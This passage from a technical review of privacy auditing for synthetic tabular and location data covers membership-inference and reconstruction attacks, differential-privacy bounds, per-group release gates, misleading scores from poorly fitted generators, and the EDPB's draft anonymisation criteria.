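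These intervals assume independent trials, but a thousand records tested against one release all depend on the same fit. Amin and colleagues avoid this problem by using coin flips to decide who was in their training set, and they look only at the people the attack flags. If the generator satisfies ε-differential privacy, each flagged person is a member with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), even after the tester has seen the release. The number of members among the flagged people then gives a bound on ε.

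In the hospital example, an attack that flags only exact copies is right about all 300 people it flags, which shows with 95% confidence that ε is at least 4.6. If the table had 1,000 patients and the attack found 30 copies, the share of exposed people would be the same but the bound would be about 2.3. With three copies the bound is zero, because random guesses would be right about all three people one time in eight. But an exact copy of a long and unusual record is very unlikely to arise by chance, so a bound near zero is no reason to ignore one.

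### Picking the best of many attacks

Testers usually keep the highest of many attack results, which makes a false alarm more likely. If 13 independent attacks each have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a safe release, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49%. Real attacks overlap, so the actual figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the bounds the tester computes. With 13 attacks and two rates for each, every bound gets about 0.2%. If the best of the 13 attacks flagged 100 members and 10 non-members in the example above, this correction lowers its bound on ε from 1.5 to about 1.2. Choosing the best attack on one half of the records and testing it on the other, as suggested earlier, also lowers the bound to about 1.2 if the rates stay the same, because the sample is half as large.

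Choosing the best threshold for a single attack causes the same problem. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) fixes its thresholds on separate calibration runs and then divides the permitted error among the thresholds. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) makes a similar correction. One method in *PrivacyGuard* (2025), an auditing toolkit, instead calculates an interval for each threshold and reports the highest upper end. That could be useful as a cautious warning, but it cannot prove that a generator breaks its guarantee.

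*AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies the same discipline to the separate question of whether a release is accurate enough for a stated use. The data holder commits to the candidate releases, the analyses and the tolerances before opening the audit data. Under the paper's rule for sample size, going from 35 checks to 350 requires only about a third more records, while halving the margin for error requires four times as many.

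### Pooled scores hide small groups

All the scores so far treat the members as one pool. Tapre studied how this affects an automatic *release gate*, a program that attacks a candidate release and then passes or blocks it without human intervention. Tapre founded a company that is developing Grafta, a synthetic-table product with such a gate. Evidence that simple pooled checks fail could help sell a more elaborate product, but the paper also reports that Tapre's own gate failed every time.

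The gate runs each attack at an FPR of 1% and measures the *leak*:

u = (TPR − FPR) / (1 − FPR).

This is the control-adjusted risk with the false positive rate as the baseline. In the hospital example, it is (0.0397 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 0.03, which equals the share of patients whose records the generator copied. More generally, a fully exposed group that makes up a share g of the table adds only g to the pooled leak if the attack does no better than chance on everyone else. A check with a tolerance of 5% therefore cannot fail because of a group smaller than 5%.

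Tapre turned the leak, u, into a score of 100 − 15 × u / t, where t is the tolerance, and set the pass mark at 85. With a 5% tolerance, the hospital's release scores 91 and passes.

Tests on the diabetes table described earlier and a public table of bank customers confirmed the rule. Tapre reduced the rarer outcome to 3% of the training rows and built a release that exposed all of those rows and no others. A distance attack found all 741 exposed records in the bank table and all 1,678 in the diabetes table. But the attack's pooled scores were about 90 to 91, so the releases passed. The same check correctly failed them at tolerances of 2% and 3%. With a pooled density-ratio attack, the releases passed at all three tolerances, so a strict tolerance doesn't help if the attack misses the exposed people.

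Partial leaks are even easier to miss, because each group adds only its own leak times its share of the table to the pooled result. In one test, Tapre filled the rare class with interpolations between real rare-class records, a common way to rebalance a table. This exposed about 16% of the rare-class members, but the release passed the pooled distance check at every tolerance in all three runs. With a 5% tolerance, a group with a 16% leak would have to make up almost a third of the table for the release to fail the check.

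Tapre also tested four ordinary generators, including CTGAN and TVAE, on the bank table and found no leak above tolerance, overall or in the rare class. Pooling is a real danger, but this experiment does not show that popular generators commonly expose a whole group.

Other researchers have found uneven leaks in more realistic settings. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), which studied predictive models, found that minority groups leaked more on every dataset. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) found that about a tenth of the records carried roughly 40% of the leakage that remained under differential privacy. Part of that concentration could be measurement noise, since the highest tenth of any set of noisy measurements accounts for more than a tenth of the total. But they also compared whole groups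 and found that, at every ε they tested, differential privacy removed less of the leakage from unusual records than from random ones.

### How many people a group needs

Each group can be scored separately, but a small group may contain too few people to test. Tapre calculated two minimum group sizes.

The first is the size at which a test can be expected to notice a leak at all. Suppose a group's leak is exactly at the 5% tolerance. The attack then flags each member with a probability of 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0595, and misses all n members with a probability of 0.9405^n. For this to be below 5%, n must be at least

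ln(0.05) / ln(0.9405) = 48.8,

which means 49 people. In a smaller group, a leak at the limit would produce no hits at all more than one time in twenty.

The second is the size at which a safe group will usually pass. Even if nothing leaks, the attack flags about 1% of members by chance, and the group passes only if the tester can be 95% confident that its true TPR is at most 5.95%. With 49 members, a safe group passes only if none are flagged, which happens 61% of the time. With 151 members, up to three can be flagged, and the group passes 93% of the time. With 152 members, a fourth is allowed, and the group passes 98% of the time. The probability stays above 95% for every larger group, so the minimum is 152.

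A stricter tolerance needs larger groups:

| Tolerance | Members needed to notice a leak | Members needed for a safe group to pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 100 | 566 |
| 3% | 74 | 296 |
| 5% | 49 | 152 |

Each group also needs about 100 non-members to set the threshold. Attribute inference needs far larger groups because of its high baseline. With a 5% tolerance, it needs about 5,300 members and 5,300 controls at the lowest baseline Tapre measured (38%), and about 9,800 of each at the highest (53%). None of the rare classes in Tapre's tables was that large.

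Two other public tables had only 13 and 27 rare-class records after Tapre reduced that class to 3% of the rows. Even with no hits, those groups could score at most about 41 and 71, so they would have failed the gate whatever the release contained.

### Three gates that blocked safe data

Tapre built three versions of the per-group gate and tested them on planted controls. The clean control was a set of real records from people outside the training data, so the gate should have passed it. The other controls were releases with known faults, and every version blocked them.

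| Version | Tests | Clean control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3 splits of the bank table, each at 3 tolerances | Passed 0 of 9 |
| Second | The same 3 splits | 6 to 14 checks unresolved on every split |
| Third | 5 new splits from both tables | Passed 0 of 5 at every tolerance |

The first version failed because the confidence intervals were too wide. For one age band, the measured leak from attribute inference was zero, but the upper confidence bound was 9.6%, nearly twice the tolerance. The second version narrowed the intervals and almost eliminated false alarms, but many groups were still too small to give a result. Tapre had designed the changes after seeing the first results, so the second round could not count as a fresh test.

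Tapre fixed the third version in advance and ran it on unseen splits. It failed partly because of a mistake in a usefulness check, which required the release to cover 80% of the holdout. The clean release was half the size of the holdout, so even a perfect sample would have covered only about a third. Some groups also contained only one or two people. Without the usefulness checks, the clean control passed on two of the five splits at tolerances of 2% and 5%, and on none at 3%.

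The number of checks mattered too, since each release had to pass between 52 and 102 of them. If 52 independent checks each pass safe data 95% of the time, all of them pass only about 7% of the time. But the effect of many checks depends on what the gate demands. Tapre tried two rules on 50 clean releases of the bank table, with 54 checks for each:

- The first rule blocks a release if any check shows evidence of a leak. It passed 13 of the 50, and 47 after a correction for the number of checks.
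- The second rule passes a release only if every check shows that the leak is within the tolerance. It passed 46 of the 50 at a tolerance of 5%, but only 2 at 2%, because some groups were too small.

The second rule is the safer choice for a privacy gate because it protects the people in the data, while the first protects publishers from false alarms. However, correcting for the number of checks makes the second rule stricter, so it can only work if the groups are large enough.

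The evidence is limited because an AI coding agent built the main test system and ran the experiments, and the code and logs are private. A separate program, also written for the paper, reproduced the pooling rule and the minimum group sizes, but nobody outside the project appears to have repeated the gate tests.

### People whom neither score protects

With a 5% tolerance and 10,000 patients, a pooled check can detect a fully exposed group only if it has more than 500 people. Scoring each group separately works for groups of at least 152 people. A group of 100 patients could therefore be fully exposed without either method reliably detecting it. Lowering the tolerance to 2% lets the pooled check detect groups of more than 200, but scoring groups separately then requires at least 566 people per group.

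The tester also has to decide in advance which groups to score. That may not be possible, because Sun and colleagues found that, in synthetic text, no attribute they examined predicted which records would leak. The records most at risk also changed between generators and between releases. In tables, the ranking by distance to neighbours that Meeus and colleagues proposed did identify people at higher risk.

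*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) argues that even TPR at a low FPR fails to measure individual privacy when testers pool it over a population, and proposes testing the least private records instead. This does not require large groups, because the minimum sizes refer to the number of trials, not people. In the fixed-table game described earlier, each refit with or without one person's record is a new trial.

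For the man from Harbour, a tolerance of 5% would take about 250 fits, 152 with his record and 100 without. If the generator needs an hour per fit, that is more than ten days of computation for one patient. Where that is not feasible, a single person can be reported as "not assessed", but never as "passed", following Tapre's advice for groups that are too small.

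## Why generators that fit the data badly can score as private

An attack can only use information in the release, so a generator that learned little from the real records scores as private. A program that ignored the clinic's table and printed random ages and districts would defeat every attack described so far, but its output would be useless. An organisation that attacks several candidate releases and publishes the one with the lowest attack score may therefore be choosing the model that fits the data worst.

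### A generator with adjustable noise

The problem is easy to calculate for a simple generator trained on 100 numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To produce a synthetic number, the generator picks one of the 100 at random and adds normally distributed noise of width h. A small h produces near copies of the training numbers, and a large h hides the shape of their distribution.

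Suppose one member has the value 0, at the centre of the distribution. Their record adds a bump to the output, with a height at 0 of 1/(100 × h × √(2π)). Averaged over possible training sets, the whole output is a wider bell curve with standard deviation √(1 + h²), and its height at 0 is 1/(√(1 + h²) × √(2π)). Dividing the height of the bump by the height of the curve gives the proportion by which the member raises the density:

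increase = √(1 + h²) / (100 × h).

A member with a more unusual value x has fewer neighbours, which multiplies the increase by e^(x² / (2 + 2h²)).

| Noise width h | Standard deviation of the output | Increase from a member at 0 | Increase from a member at 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 100% | 9,000% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 10% | 870% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.4% | 13% |

A larger h always looks more private. At h = 10, the member at 0 raises the density by only 1%, but about three-quarters of the synthetic numbers lie more than 3 from the centre, compared with 0.3% of values in the real distribution.

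An attack score also can't show which reductions in leakage are worth the loss of fit. Raising h from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the typical member's influence by 90% and barely changes the output's standard deviation, so it is worth doing. Raising h from 0.1 to 1 cuts the remaining influence by 86% but makes the standard deviation 41% too large.

In a similar experiment on Californian housing data, van Breugel and colleagues plotted the AUC of their density-ratio attack against the distance between each release and held-out real data. Adding increasing amounts of noise to the training records gave a curve from accurate and leaky to inaccurate and safe. Three neural generators (WGAN-GP, PATE-GAN and CTGAN) were less accurate than noisy records with the same AUC. TVAE, PrivBayes and one other model were among the best choices, depending on how much leakage the publisher would accept. The AUC alone does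 not show whether a generator is more accurate than noisy copies of the real records.

### Low leakage from an uninformative release

Some low attack scores are correct. In Golob and colleagues' income test on 1,000 Adult rows, where guessing scores 50%, attacks on CTGAN scored 51.2% for members and 50.7% for people outside the training data. CTGAN had memorised almost nothing about its members' incomes and had learned almost nothing about how income relates to age, education or occupation, so a researcher using the release to study income would do about as badly as the attacker.

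MWEM-PGM, a differentially private generator with ε = 1, got nearly the same result, with 51.0% on members and 50.7% on others. Its guarantee covers every attack, while CTGAN has no guarantee and could start to leak with more data or longer training. In a separate test with 10,000 rows and nine hidden columns, a random forest scored 21.2% against CTGAN, about twice the 10.5% from guessing, so CTGAN passes on more information when it has more to learn from.

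A release can also be uninformative about one group and accurate about the rest. Tapre fitted TVAE to data on bank customers in which 3% of the training rows had the rarer outcome. A faithful release of 4,521 rows would have contained about 136 people with that outcome, but TVAE's releases contained between zero and two. The group's privacy score averaged 97.2, far above the pass mark of 85. The releases probably leaked little about these people because they contained almost no information about them, but they also left researchers almost no data for studying the group.

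### Attacks that look in the wrong place

Some low attack scores understate the privacy risk, because a badly fitted generator can make the attack less accurate while still exposing people. Density-ratio attacks are especially prone to this because a poor fit distorts the ratios they rely on.

Suppose a generator is fitted to 1,000 patients from a population in which a fifth of people are under 30, but three-fifths of the people it produces are under 30. Everyone under 30 gets a ratio of 3, whether or not they were members, and most older people get about 0.5. The generator has also memorised ten older patients, whose ratio is 2. In a well-fitted release, a ratio of 2 would stand out, and the attack would flag only those ten. Here, a threshold low enough to flag them also flags every young person in the holdout, which gives an FPR of 20%. At an FPR of 1%, the attack does no better than guessing.

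Density-ratio attacks can miss people even when their exposure is certain. In Tapre's planted release that exposed every rare-class diabetes patient, the density-ratio attack found fewer than 220 of the roughly 1,678 people the distance attack found.

Shadow models avoid the problem with young patients, because the excess appears in releases made both with and without the target. But they can fail for other reasons. Zuo and colleagues used ten pairs of shadow models per test, whereas Meeus and colleagues fitted 4,000 per person. The target in Zuo's tests was an arbitrary record with a deliberately wrong label. The table shows some of Zuo's results on the Adult data. Accuracy is averaged over high and low earners, so guessing gives 50%.

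| Release | Share of high earners | Accuracy of an income classifier trained on it | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data | 23.9% | 81.8% | not tested |
| CTGAN | 25.3% | 71.8% | 50.5% |
| TabDiff (diffusion) | 22.8% | 68.4% | 50.7% |
| Private TVAE, ε = 10 | 0.00% | 50.0% | 50.2% |

The private TVAE had collapsed and produced practically no high earners, so a classifier trained on its output had nothing to learn. The TVAE's attack score is almost the same as those of two much more informative releases. The attack seldom worked on any generator, so these scores can't be used to rank the three by privacy.

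A tester can check whether an attack works on a particular release by planting a leak in it. For example, they can replace ten of the synthetic rows with the records of ten members and run the attack again. If the attack misses all ten, its original low score is very weak evidence of privacy. If it finds them, it can detect exact copies in that generator's distorted output, though it might still miss subtler leaks.

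### Raw scores that penalise a faithful release

Reconstruction scores can also make an accurate generator look dangerous. In the same experiment on 1,000 Adult rows, attacks scored 73.7% on Synthpop's members, 22.5 points more than on CTGAN's. Attacks on people outside the training data also scored 21.4 points higher for Synthpop, so almost all of CTGAN's advantage came from learning less about the population. Synthpop's memorisation gap was only about one point larger than CTGAN's.

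Golob and colleagues found a similar tendency across nine generators. The better a classifier trained on the release predicted real people's incomes, the better a random forest could reconstruct hidden attributes (rank correlation 0.63). With only nine generators, the correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but some connection is hard to avoid because the classifier and the attack use the release in much the same way.

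A publisher who considers inferences about the population harmful may still want a low raw score. Removing the income column from an accurate release would then be better than publishing an inaccurate one, which would also spoil every other analysis.

### When raising epsilon stops mattering

Golob and colleagues tested six differentially private generators on the Adult data with ε from 0.1 to 1,000, and found that leakage rose mostly at the lower values. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, the average reconstruction score rose by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the generator. Between 10 and 1,000, the change ranged from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 3.4. The random forest's score against MST, for example, rose from 16.0% at ε = 0.1 to 24.1% at ε = 10, and then only to 25.4% at ε = 1,000. The random forest scored 38.9% against TabDDPM, which has no privacy noise.

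At ε = 1,000, the score probably stays low because these generators can represent only part of the data. The guarantee gives practically no protection at that ε, so it can't be the reason. MST builds its release from counts over a few combinations of columns, and once those counts are accurate, reducing the noise further has little effect. If it counts patients by age and district, and by district and stage, the release can show that older patients live in Harbour and that Harbour has many severe cases, but not that the severe cases in Harbour are the older patients, however large ε is.

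A generator can remain vulnerable to membership inference after reconstruction plateaus, because reconstruction needs detailed patterns across many columns, while membership inference only has to determine whether a person was in the training data. Golob and colleagues cite another benchmark in which membership attacks on MST kept improving up to ε = 1,000. Scassola and colleagues' attack on the most isolated person in the Adult data had an AUC of 0.80 at ε = 1,000 against PrivBayes, one of the six generators in Golob and colleagues' study.

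The plateau may not hold for other kinds of generators. Five of the six that Golob and colleagues tested rely on counts over a few columns, and the sixth (PrivateGSD) evolves a synthetic population by repeated trial and selection. They did not test neural networks trained with differential privacy.

### Poor fit does not protect people

A generator can fit the data badly and still leak it, as when a GAN collapses onto a few of its training records. A publisher therefore can't count on gaining privacy by giving up accuracy.

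Suppose the generator with adjustable noise collapses and uses only five of its 100 training points, with h = 0.01. Five points represent the population very poorly, but a member near the centre who is one of the five raises the density there by about 2,000%, compared with 100% before the collapse. As in the earlier example of five exposed members, the AUC would stay close to 0.5, so the release would look harmless as well as useless.

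Byun and colleagues saw quality and privacy get worse together in a real generator. For the four datasets where leakage was highest, they gave the language model LLaMA 3.3 70B a few real rows and asked for more like them. The table shows the highest AUC among their attacks, overall and for rows with rare values, and how well the synthetic data preserved correlations between columns (1 is perfect).

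| Prompt | AUC | AUC on rare rows | Correlation similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 0.814 | 0.979 | 0.232 |
| Without summary statistics | 0.878 | 0.904 | 0.200 |
| Ten rows at a time | 0.702 | 0.740 | 0.036 |
| Less random output (temperature 0.1) | 0.811 | 0.842 | 0.222 |

Removing the summary statistics, such as column averages, made the release leakier and less accurate, probably because the model then had little except the individual rows to work from. Showing the model only ten rows at a time reduced the leak to an AUC of 0.702, which is still high, and destroyed nearly all the correlations.

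Byun and colleagues recommend the smaller batches as part of a set of changes that they say keeps over 90% of the original fidelity. That is roughly true of individual columns, whose similarity to the real ones fell by 11% with small batches. But correlation similarity fell by 84%, so the data would lose most of its usefulness for studying relationships between columns. Byun and colleagues attribute the privacy gain mainly to rare values disappearing from the output.

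### The public-transport benchmark

Wu and colleagues compared 12 generators on two weeks of smart-card trips from Hong Kong's metro, training them on 140,725 trips by 9,000 passengers. PATE-GAN and Priv-BN (another name for PrivBayes) had the best privacy scores, but they failed on realism and on usefulness for later analysis. Priv-BN's trips clustered at unrealistically early hours, and PATE-GAN's start times were concentrated at times when few people travel.

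The way the benchmark calculates privacy rewards this kind of failure. One part of the score is a ratio:

ratio = average distance from synthetic trips to their nearest real trips / average distance from real trips to their nearest other real trips.

A ratio well below 1 suggests copying, and a ratio of 1 means that synthetic trips lie as close to real ones as real ones do to each other. As the ratio rises above 1, synthetic trips become less like real ones. The benchmark treats every increase as better privacy, so a generator that produced many metro trips at four in the morning could get an excellent score. The other part of the score, the average membership probability that a random forest assigns to synthetic trips, does not penalize impossible trips either.

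The benchmark then rescales each measure so that the best generator gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Suppose three generators have ratios of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which become scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. If a fourth generator that produces unrealistic trips is added with a ratio of 5, it scores 1 and the other scores become 0, 0.02 and 0.05, although those generators' releases have not changed. Capping the ratio at 1 before rescaling would fix both problems.

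Both winners use differential privacy, so their releases may be safe, but the privacy score is poor evidence of that. Wu and colleagues also reported realism and usefulness, so readers can see that something went wrong. CTGAN came third on privacy but first on the average of the three scores.

Few other studies of location data allow such a comparison. Bouras and colleagues report AUCs of 0.70 for MoveSim and about 0.5 for three other trace generators, but give no fidelity scores, so the gap could mean that MoveSim memorised more or that the others learned less. Cherigui and colleagues found that most papers on neural trace generators don't evaluate privacy, and that each chooses its own quality measures, so even their fidelity results are hard to compare. Testing privacy with a classifier that separates real traces from synthetic ones has the opposite flaw, because poor fit then counts as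 a privacy leak.

### Comparing generators at equal fidelity

The simplest remedy is to compare attack scores only between generators that fit the data about equally well. Synthpop and TabDDPM fit the data best in Golob and colleagues' tests, so poor fit can't explain why TabDDPM's memorisation gap was eight times as large as Synthpop's. This difference is good evidence that TabDDPM memorises more.

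It is hard to decide when two generators fit the data equally well, because measures of fit can disagree. Zuo and colleagues found that CTGAN and a Gaussian copula, which is a simple statistical generator, were nearly equal on the Adult data by two common measures. The copula scored 0.885 and CTGAN 0.855 for the similarity of individual columns, and they scored 0.825 and 0.845 for pairs of columns. But a classifier trained on the copula's synthetic data was right only 51.6% of the time, against 71.8% for CTGAN's.

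Matching generators on how well they reproduce individual columns is also an unreliable way to compare their privacy. TVAE and MST with ε = 0.1 matched the real columns almost equally well, but the random forest's score was 50% higher against TVAE. PrivBayes with ε = 1,000 reproduced the columns as well as a second sample of real data would, yet it was harder to attack than three neural generators that reproduced them much worse. Matching generators on the analysis the data will be used for, such as predicting disease stage, makes more sense, but the comparison then holds only for that use.

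### Plotting leakage against fidelity

When no two generators fit equally well, a tester can plot attack success against fidelity, as van Breugel and colleagues did. The plot should include several settings of each generator, because settings can matter as much as the type of generator. For example, ADS-GAN is a GAN with an adjustable penalty for resembling its training data. Raising the penalty at first improved both privacy and accuracy because the generator overfitted less, but raising it further made accuracy collapse. Testing only one setting could have made the model look far better or worse than it is.

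The two axes also have to measure different things. Cherigui and colleagues advise against measuring the usefulness of synthetic traces by their distance to the closest real ones, because copying would then count as quality. They recommend calculating the same statistic separately for each dataset and comparing the results, for example the typical distance between two real traces and between two synthetic ones. They also suggest checking whether the traces are physically possible and work for tasks such as predicting traffic, since synthetic traces can match the averages and still pass through walls.

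A plot still relies on the attack. If a generator's distortions make the attack fail, that generator's point appears in the safe part of the plot, and readers can't tell from its position that this is a mistake.

### Bad generators as reference points

A tester can make the plot easier to read by adding releases that are bad on purpose:

- A full copy of the training data should have perfect fidelity and very high attack success. If it doesn't, the attack is broken.
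- Training records with increasing amounts of noise give a curve that a serious generator ought to beat.
- A shuffled table, in which each column keeps its real values but in random order, shows what a release scores when it preserves no relationships between columns.

The shuffled table matches every individual column perfectly, so a fidelity measure that ranks it above the candidates misses the relationships between columns that most users need. Tapre's planted controls included a shuffled table. If a candidate's attack score is no lower than the shuffled table's and its classifier does no better, there is no reason to choose it.

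These references have limits. Adding noise works for ages and coordinates but has no obvious meaning for a district or a diagnosis, so the tester has to choose how often to swap categories, and the curve depends on that choice. A shuffled table can also leak, because a unique value in a column, such as an extreme income, still reveals that the person was in the data. A generator that beats every reference on average can still leak information about a few people.

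### Usefulness for small groups

Average fidelity would probably have missed the bank customers that TVAE left out, because they were only 3% of the table. Comparing the number of rows in each group with the number in the real data would have caught the problem. Tapre's gate also required a classifier trained on the release to do at least 80% as well as one trained on real data, even in the group where it did worst.

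Another check is coverage, the share of holdout records whose closest neighbour is in the release and not among the other holdout records. Tapre's fixed minimum of 80% blocked even clean data, because the right target depends on the size of the release. If the release has m rows and the holdout has h, a perfect release would cover about

m / (m + h − 1)

of the holdout, because each of the other records is equally likely to be the closest. A tester should compare the measured coverage with this figure.

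Small groups remain hard to assess because there are few real people to test on. With 49 people, a classifier's measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so a drop from 80% to 70% could easily be due to chance.

Changes that protect a small group can also make the release useless for studying it. When Byun and colleagues made LLaMA's output less random, the AUC on rare rows fell from 0.979 to 0.842. Correlation similarity hardly changed, but rare values became much less common in the one column they plotted. For groups of one or two people, such as elderly patients from Harbour, privacy and accuracy unavoidably conflict, because any accurate statistic about the group describes those individuals.

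## Using the scores to decide on a release

A data owner can use attack results to compare generators and to hold back a leaky release. In the European Union, the results also bear on whether a release is legally anonymous. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data but not anonymous data, so an owner who calls a release anonymous is claiming that the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

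### European rules on anonymous data

Since a 2014 opinion, European regulators have judged anonymity by three risks: *singling out* (isolating one person's record), *linkability* (connecting records about the same person) and *inference* (deducing a hidden attribute). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, updates these criteria in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) and renames them No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. It adopted the guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026 and, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports, invited comments until 30 October. The 2014 opinion stands until the EDPB finalises the new guidelines.

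The draft builds on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had passed comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The EDPB reads the ruling to mean that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on who could realistically identify the people. The Board still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the Board. The law firm SKW Schwarz notes that the case isn't over, because the Court sent it back to a lower court.

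The European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR. The compromise text that EU governments were discussing in May 2026 drops it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

Under the ruling, the choice of which attackers to test against is a legal matter. If a city publishes traces online, anyone can attack them, and the EDPB lists neighbours, investigative journalists, rogue employees and cybercriminals among the people to consider. If a hospital gives a table to one research institute, the tester can concentrate on the institute and anyone likely to get the table from it. A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but the EDPB accepts it only as a supplement to technical protection. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would bother to attack, and it expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper. An owner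 therefore can't assume that the days of computation needed for shadow models will deter an attacker.

### Matching attacks to the criteria

| Criterion | A release fails if | Attacks that test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Record Isolation | It contains a unique combination of values that relates to one person | Search for copies and near copies; Anonymeter's singling-out attack |
| No Linkage | An attacker can match it to other data about the same person | Anonymeter's linkage attack |
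| No Inference | An attacker can deduce something about a person that depends on that person's data | Membership inference; reconstruction |

A release that meets all three criteria counts as anonymous. If it fails one, the owner has to investigate whether the failure lets anyone identify a person. The EDPB places membership inference under the No Inference criterion and gives the example of a dataset that reveals that Alex belongs to a rowing club. Boudewijn and colleagues point out that membership inference can also model singling out.

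Linkage has the weakest tests. In 2023, Boudewijn and colleagues found only two methods that modelled linkage explicitly, one of them Anonymeter. Anonymeter's attack tests whether the release helps to join other datasets, but not whether an attacker can link the release to someone. That kind of linkage is hard to define when no synthetic row belongs to a real person. Trajectory-user linking doesn't provide the missing test for location traces, for the reasons Cherigui and colleagues gave. A tester without a suitable linkage attack should report the criterion as untested.

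No Inference is close to the distinction between memorising a person and learning about the population. An inference counts against the release only if it concerns an identifiable person, could affect their rights or interests, and was not available from general knowledge. To check this, the EDPB suggests producing the data with and without the person's record and comparing what an attacker can infer. Most generators are random, so two fits can differ even on identical records, and a sound comparison needs several fits with the record and several without. If the owner has deleted the original data, they can instead use a baseline such as the mobility model to show that the inference was possible from population data.

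Averages matter little under these rules, because the EDPB regards a dataset as anonymous only if it protects everyone in it, and an attack can succeed by identifying a single person. The hospital release that copied 300 of 10,000 patients would therefore fail, despite its AUC of 0.515. However, the attacker must be able to tell which guesses are right. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attack infers one employee's salary correctly, but nobody can tell whose, so the release doesn't fail. The number of members an attack flags without any false positives is therefore more relevant than the AUC. The draft sets no numerical pass mark and requires only that the likelihood of identification be insignificant.

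### What a privacy claim should state

For a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhao and colleagues searched about 18,200 papers from ICML, NeurIPS and ACL in 2024 and 2025 for phrases about synthetic data, privacy, and checks such as differential privacy or membership inference. At ICML 2025, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data backed up their privacy language with a guarantee or an attack.

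The audit's keyword searches are crude. They counted any word beginning with "anonym" as privacy language, so a paper that thanked its anonymous reviewers would qualify. They also counted "epsilon" as a formal guarantee, although mathematicians use the word for any small quantity. The audit supports the claim that privacy checks are rare better than it estimates how many researchers treat synthetic data as proof of privacy.

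Zhao and colleagues also compared what seven vendors say about their tools:

| Tool | Differential privacy | Evidence | Rating by Zhao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tonic.ai | Off by default | None | No guarantees |
| Hazy (SAS) | Mentioned | Unverified | No guarantees |
| YData | In sampling | Internal tests | Partial |
| Gretel | Optional | Internal tests, partnership with Google Cloud | Configurable |
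| Syntho | None | Outside evaluation | Audited |
| MOSTLY AI | Optional | Security certificates | Infrastructure only |
| DataCebo | Yes, with a stated ε | Bundled audit tool | Quantifiable |

The table is based on vendors' web pages, not on attacks against the products. Some entries are doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, MOSTLY AI has no differential privacy, and Syntho's outside evaluation concerned data quality, with no mention of a privacy audit. The security certificates show that a company handles data carefully, but they don't show what its synthetic data reveal.

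The paper proposes a *Minimum Privacy Claim Standard*. Authors should first say whether they use synthetic data to reduce risk or as evidence of privacy. If they use it as evidence, they should state three things:

1. The threat: which attacker they have in mind, and which inference they want to prevent.
2. The scope: which risks they address and which they leave open.
3. The evidence: at least one of a differential privacy guarantee with its ε, a test based on attacks, or risk figures broken down by group.

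A reviewer can apply this standard without running any code. It is easy to meet, because one badly designed attack or an ε of 1,000 would count as evidence, but readers could at least see how weak that evidence was.

### Synthetic data as a practical reduction of risk

Others value synthetic data as a practical way to keep people away from sensitive records while still letting developers work and organisations share data within limits. They consider a full privacy test for every use impractical. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) gives this view some support, suggesting that AI developers consider synthetic data as a way to collect less personal data. Zhao and colleagues accept this use and object only when people treat the use of synthetic data as evidence of privacy.

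The argument for releasing synthetic data is strongest when the alternative is to share the real records with the same people. Software testers who would otherwise work on a copy of the patient table will usually learn less about real patients from synthetic ones, even if the generator leaks. The argument is much weaker when the alternative is to share nothing, because every leak then adds to the risk.

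Some lawmakers go further than the pragmatic argument can justify. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 Utah law as an example of US legislation that classifies synthetic data as non-personal if it lacks direct identifiers, without requiring a test of what an attacker could infer.

### Flawed proofs for location traces

A differential privacy guarantee holds only if its proof is correct. *SoK* lists three errors in published methods for protecting location traces. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues had already identified the first two, and *SoK* found similar problems in other work.

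- *Noise only on what occurs in the data.* Suppose a method counts trips between districts, adds noise, and publishes only the pairs of districts with at least one real trip. If one man made the only trip from Harbour to the airport, that pair can appear only if he is in the data. Its probability is zero without him, so no ε can bound the ratio between the two cases. *SoK* cites five papers with this error.
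- *A menu of outputs taken from the data.* Some methods choose an output at random from a list and favour options that score well, such as places near the real stop. The list must be the same for every possible dataset. Six papers let it depend on the real one, so a clinic that only one person visited may be on the list only because of that person.
- *Going back to the real data.* Analysts may process a noisy result further without weakening the guarantee, but only if they don't use the original data again. One paper did.

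Methods that build on a flawed one inherit its error, so checking a published ε means checking the proof as well as the code. An owner without the expertise should pay someone to do it.

### What differential privacy costs for location traces

A correct differential privacy guarantee can make synthetic traces much less useful. In *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?*, Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, a VAE and a GAN, each with and without DP-SGD, on about 1.6 million taxi traces from Porto and on 69,504 traces from GeoLife. DP-SGD limits how much one training trace can change the model at each step and adds noise to every update. The main tests used ε = 10.

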